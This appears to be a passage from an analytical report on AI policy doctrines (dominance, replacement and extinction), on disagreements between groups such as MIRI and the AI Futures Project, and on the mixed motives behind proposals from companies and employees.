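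A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly argues that politicians who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to make a deal with China over it. He thinks those who do believe in it would probably not leave it in private hands, so he finds it odd that *AI 2040* doesn't consider a government takeover of the AI companies.

MIRI and the AI Futures Project both take loss of control of AI very seriously, but MIRI wants a halt and the AI Futures Project prefers a slowdown. They disagree about how much AI can help with alignment and how long an agreement would last.

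The three doctrines also leave out an important position. Drexler expects AI to change the world too much to fit the replacement doctrine, but he thinks several countries could control extremely powerful AI and defend themselves against one another, which fits neither the dominance nor the extinction doctrine. Because this is one of the main arguments for defense, the three doctrines are better for describing debates about racing and halting than debates about defense.

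One person can fit several doctrines at once. Amadori and colleagues use essays by Altman and Amodei as examples of the replacement doctrine, because the essays describe AI bringing enormous benefits without ending the existing political order. Yet both men signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will build AI first is typical of the dominance doctrine. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge in this way.

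Amadori and Miotti work for ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and Behrens and Alfour work for Conjecture, a London AI company. The paper describes each doctrine at length, but its conclusion calls some people on the replacement side "heedless or even dismissive of superintelligence ambitions". Narayanan and Kapoor, who have argued in detail against expecting superintelligence, would probably reject that description.

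The disagreement could become dangerous if governments hold different doctrines. A government that expects dominance might sabotage a foreign project to avoid permanent defeat, and a rival that expects only replacement would see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack on an ordinary industry.

### Private views and mixed motives

Each company's entry in the table describes the position of its leaders, and employees may disagree with them. Ya Libnan cites a report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" has 1,386 signatures. One signer, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, wrote that society might not be ready for the speed at which AI is advancing, a view that Meta's entry does not include.

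People may also ask for less than they want. A campaigner who privately favors a halt might publicly support chip tracking because it is more likely to become law. Someone who thinks chip tracking is enough would make the same request, so the two could publish identical documents. Researchers could learn more by asking each of them what they would do if every government were willing to cooperate.

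Commercial motives are just as hard to separate from sincere ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture". He argues that a large company can easily afford audits and evaluators for its one family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models can't. Exempting small models would address much of this complaint, but safety advocates worry about them too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

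Amodei has suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. This would most affect the companies that rely most on their own models for research, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is one of them. A proposal is better evidence of sincerity if it would set back its author more than the author's rivals, but Anthropic has so far committed itself to a wait of only 14 days.
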